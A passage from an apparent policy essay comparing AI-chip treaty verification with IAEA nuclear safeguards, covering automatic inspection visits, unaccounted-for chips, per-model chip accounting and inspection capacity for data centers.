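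A chip treaty should also avoid making a visit feel like an accusation. The standard nuclear terms allow special inspections when a state's information is inadequate, but Baker finds that the IAEA rarely uses them. People regard them as appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation. A chip treaty could instead make a visit automatic whenever a gap of a certain size remained after a fixed deadline.

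*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* treats visits as a fairly promising way to identify large data centers, because anyone inside would recognize the racks and cooling equipment. It also predicts that even secret government projects will have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. This is plausible for a project that began before the agreement, when nobody had a reason to avoid leaving records, but less likely for a state that plans its evasion in advance or makes its own chips.

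Some questions about a declaration will never be fully answered. The IAEA needed extra effort to resolve questions in 21 states in 2019, and notes that delays can prevent it from meeting its goals on time. A chip treaty should therefore include a procedure for the last few thousand chips that remain unaccounted for. Their serial numbers could stay on a public list, so that any repair shop, lender or buyer who later came across one could report it.

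### Where chips differ from nuclear material

Chips are much easier to count than liquid plutonium, which can't be measured exactly however good the records are. Chips come in whole numbers, and an inspector can check the identity of almost every one. In principle, a chip balance should come to zero, as with sealed fuel rods. In the invented state, the entire error of 19,400 comes from missing or unreliable records, so better record-keeping could remove most of it.

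Nuclear accounts also have separate entries for plutonium, thorium and, in many cases, several grades of uranium. Chip accounts similarly need separate entries for each model. The 65,000 missing chips would have the computing power of about 10,000 H100s if they were H20s, but more than that of 65,000 H100s if they were newer Blackwell chips.

The chip market changes quickly, which makes the accounts harder to keep. If the hypothetical state's stock doubled every year, it would add about 27,000 chips in the next month. A vendor's list that ended one month later than the declaration could create a gap larger than the standard error of the whole balance. Nuclear inspectors rarely face such growth. Data center owners may also sell chips to a broker and lease chips to a startup in the same year, while nuclear plant owners can do neither with their fuel.

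An organization about the size of the IAEA could probably inspect every large data center. Baker estimated in 2023 that the world had between 100 and 1,000 of them, although the number has grown since. The IAEA safeguards about 700 nuclear facilities and carried out 2,900 inspections in 2019. Inspectors could not visit every university, small business and warehouse with a few servers, so they would have to rely mostly on records for those.
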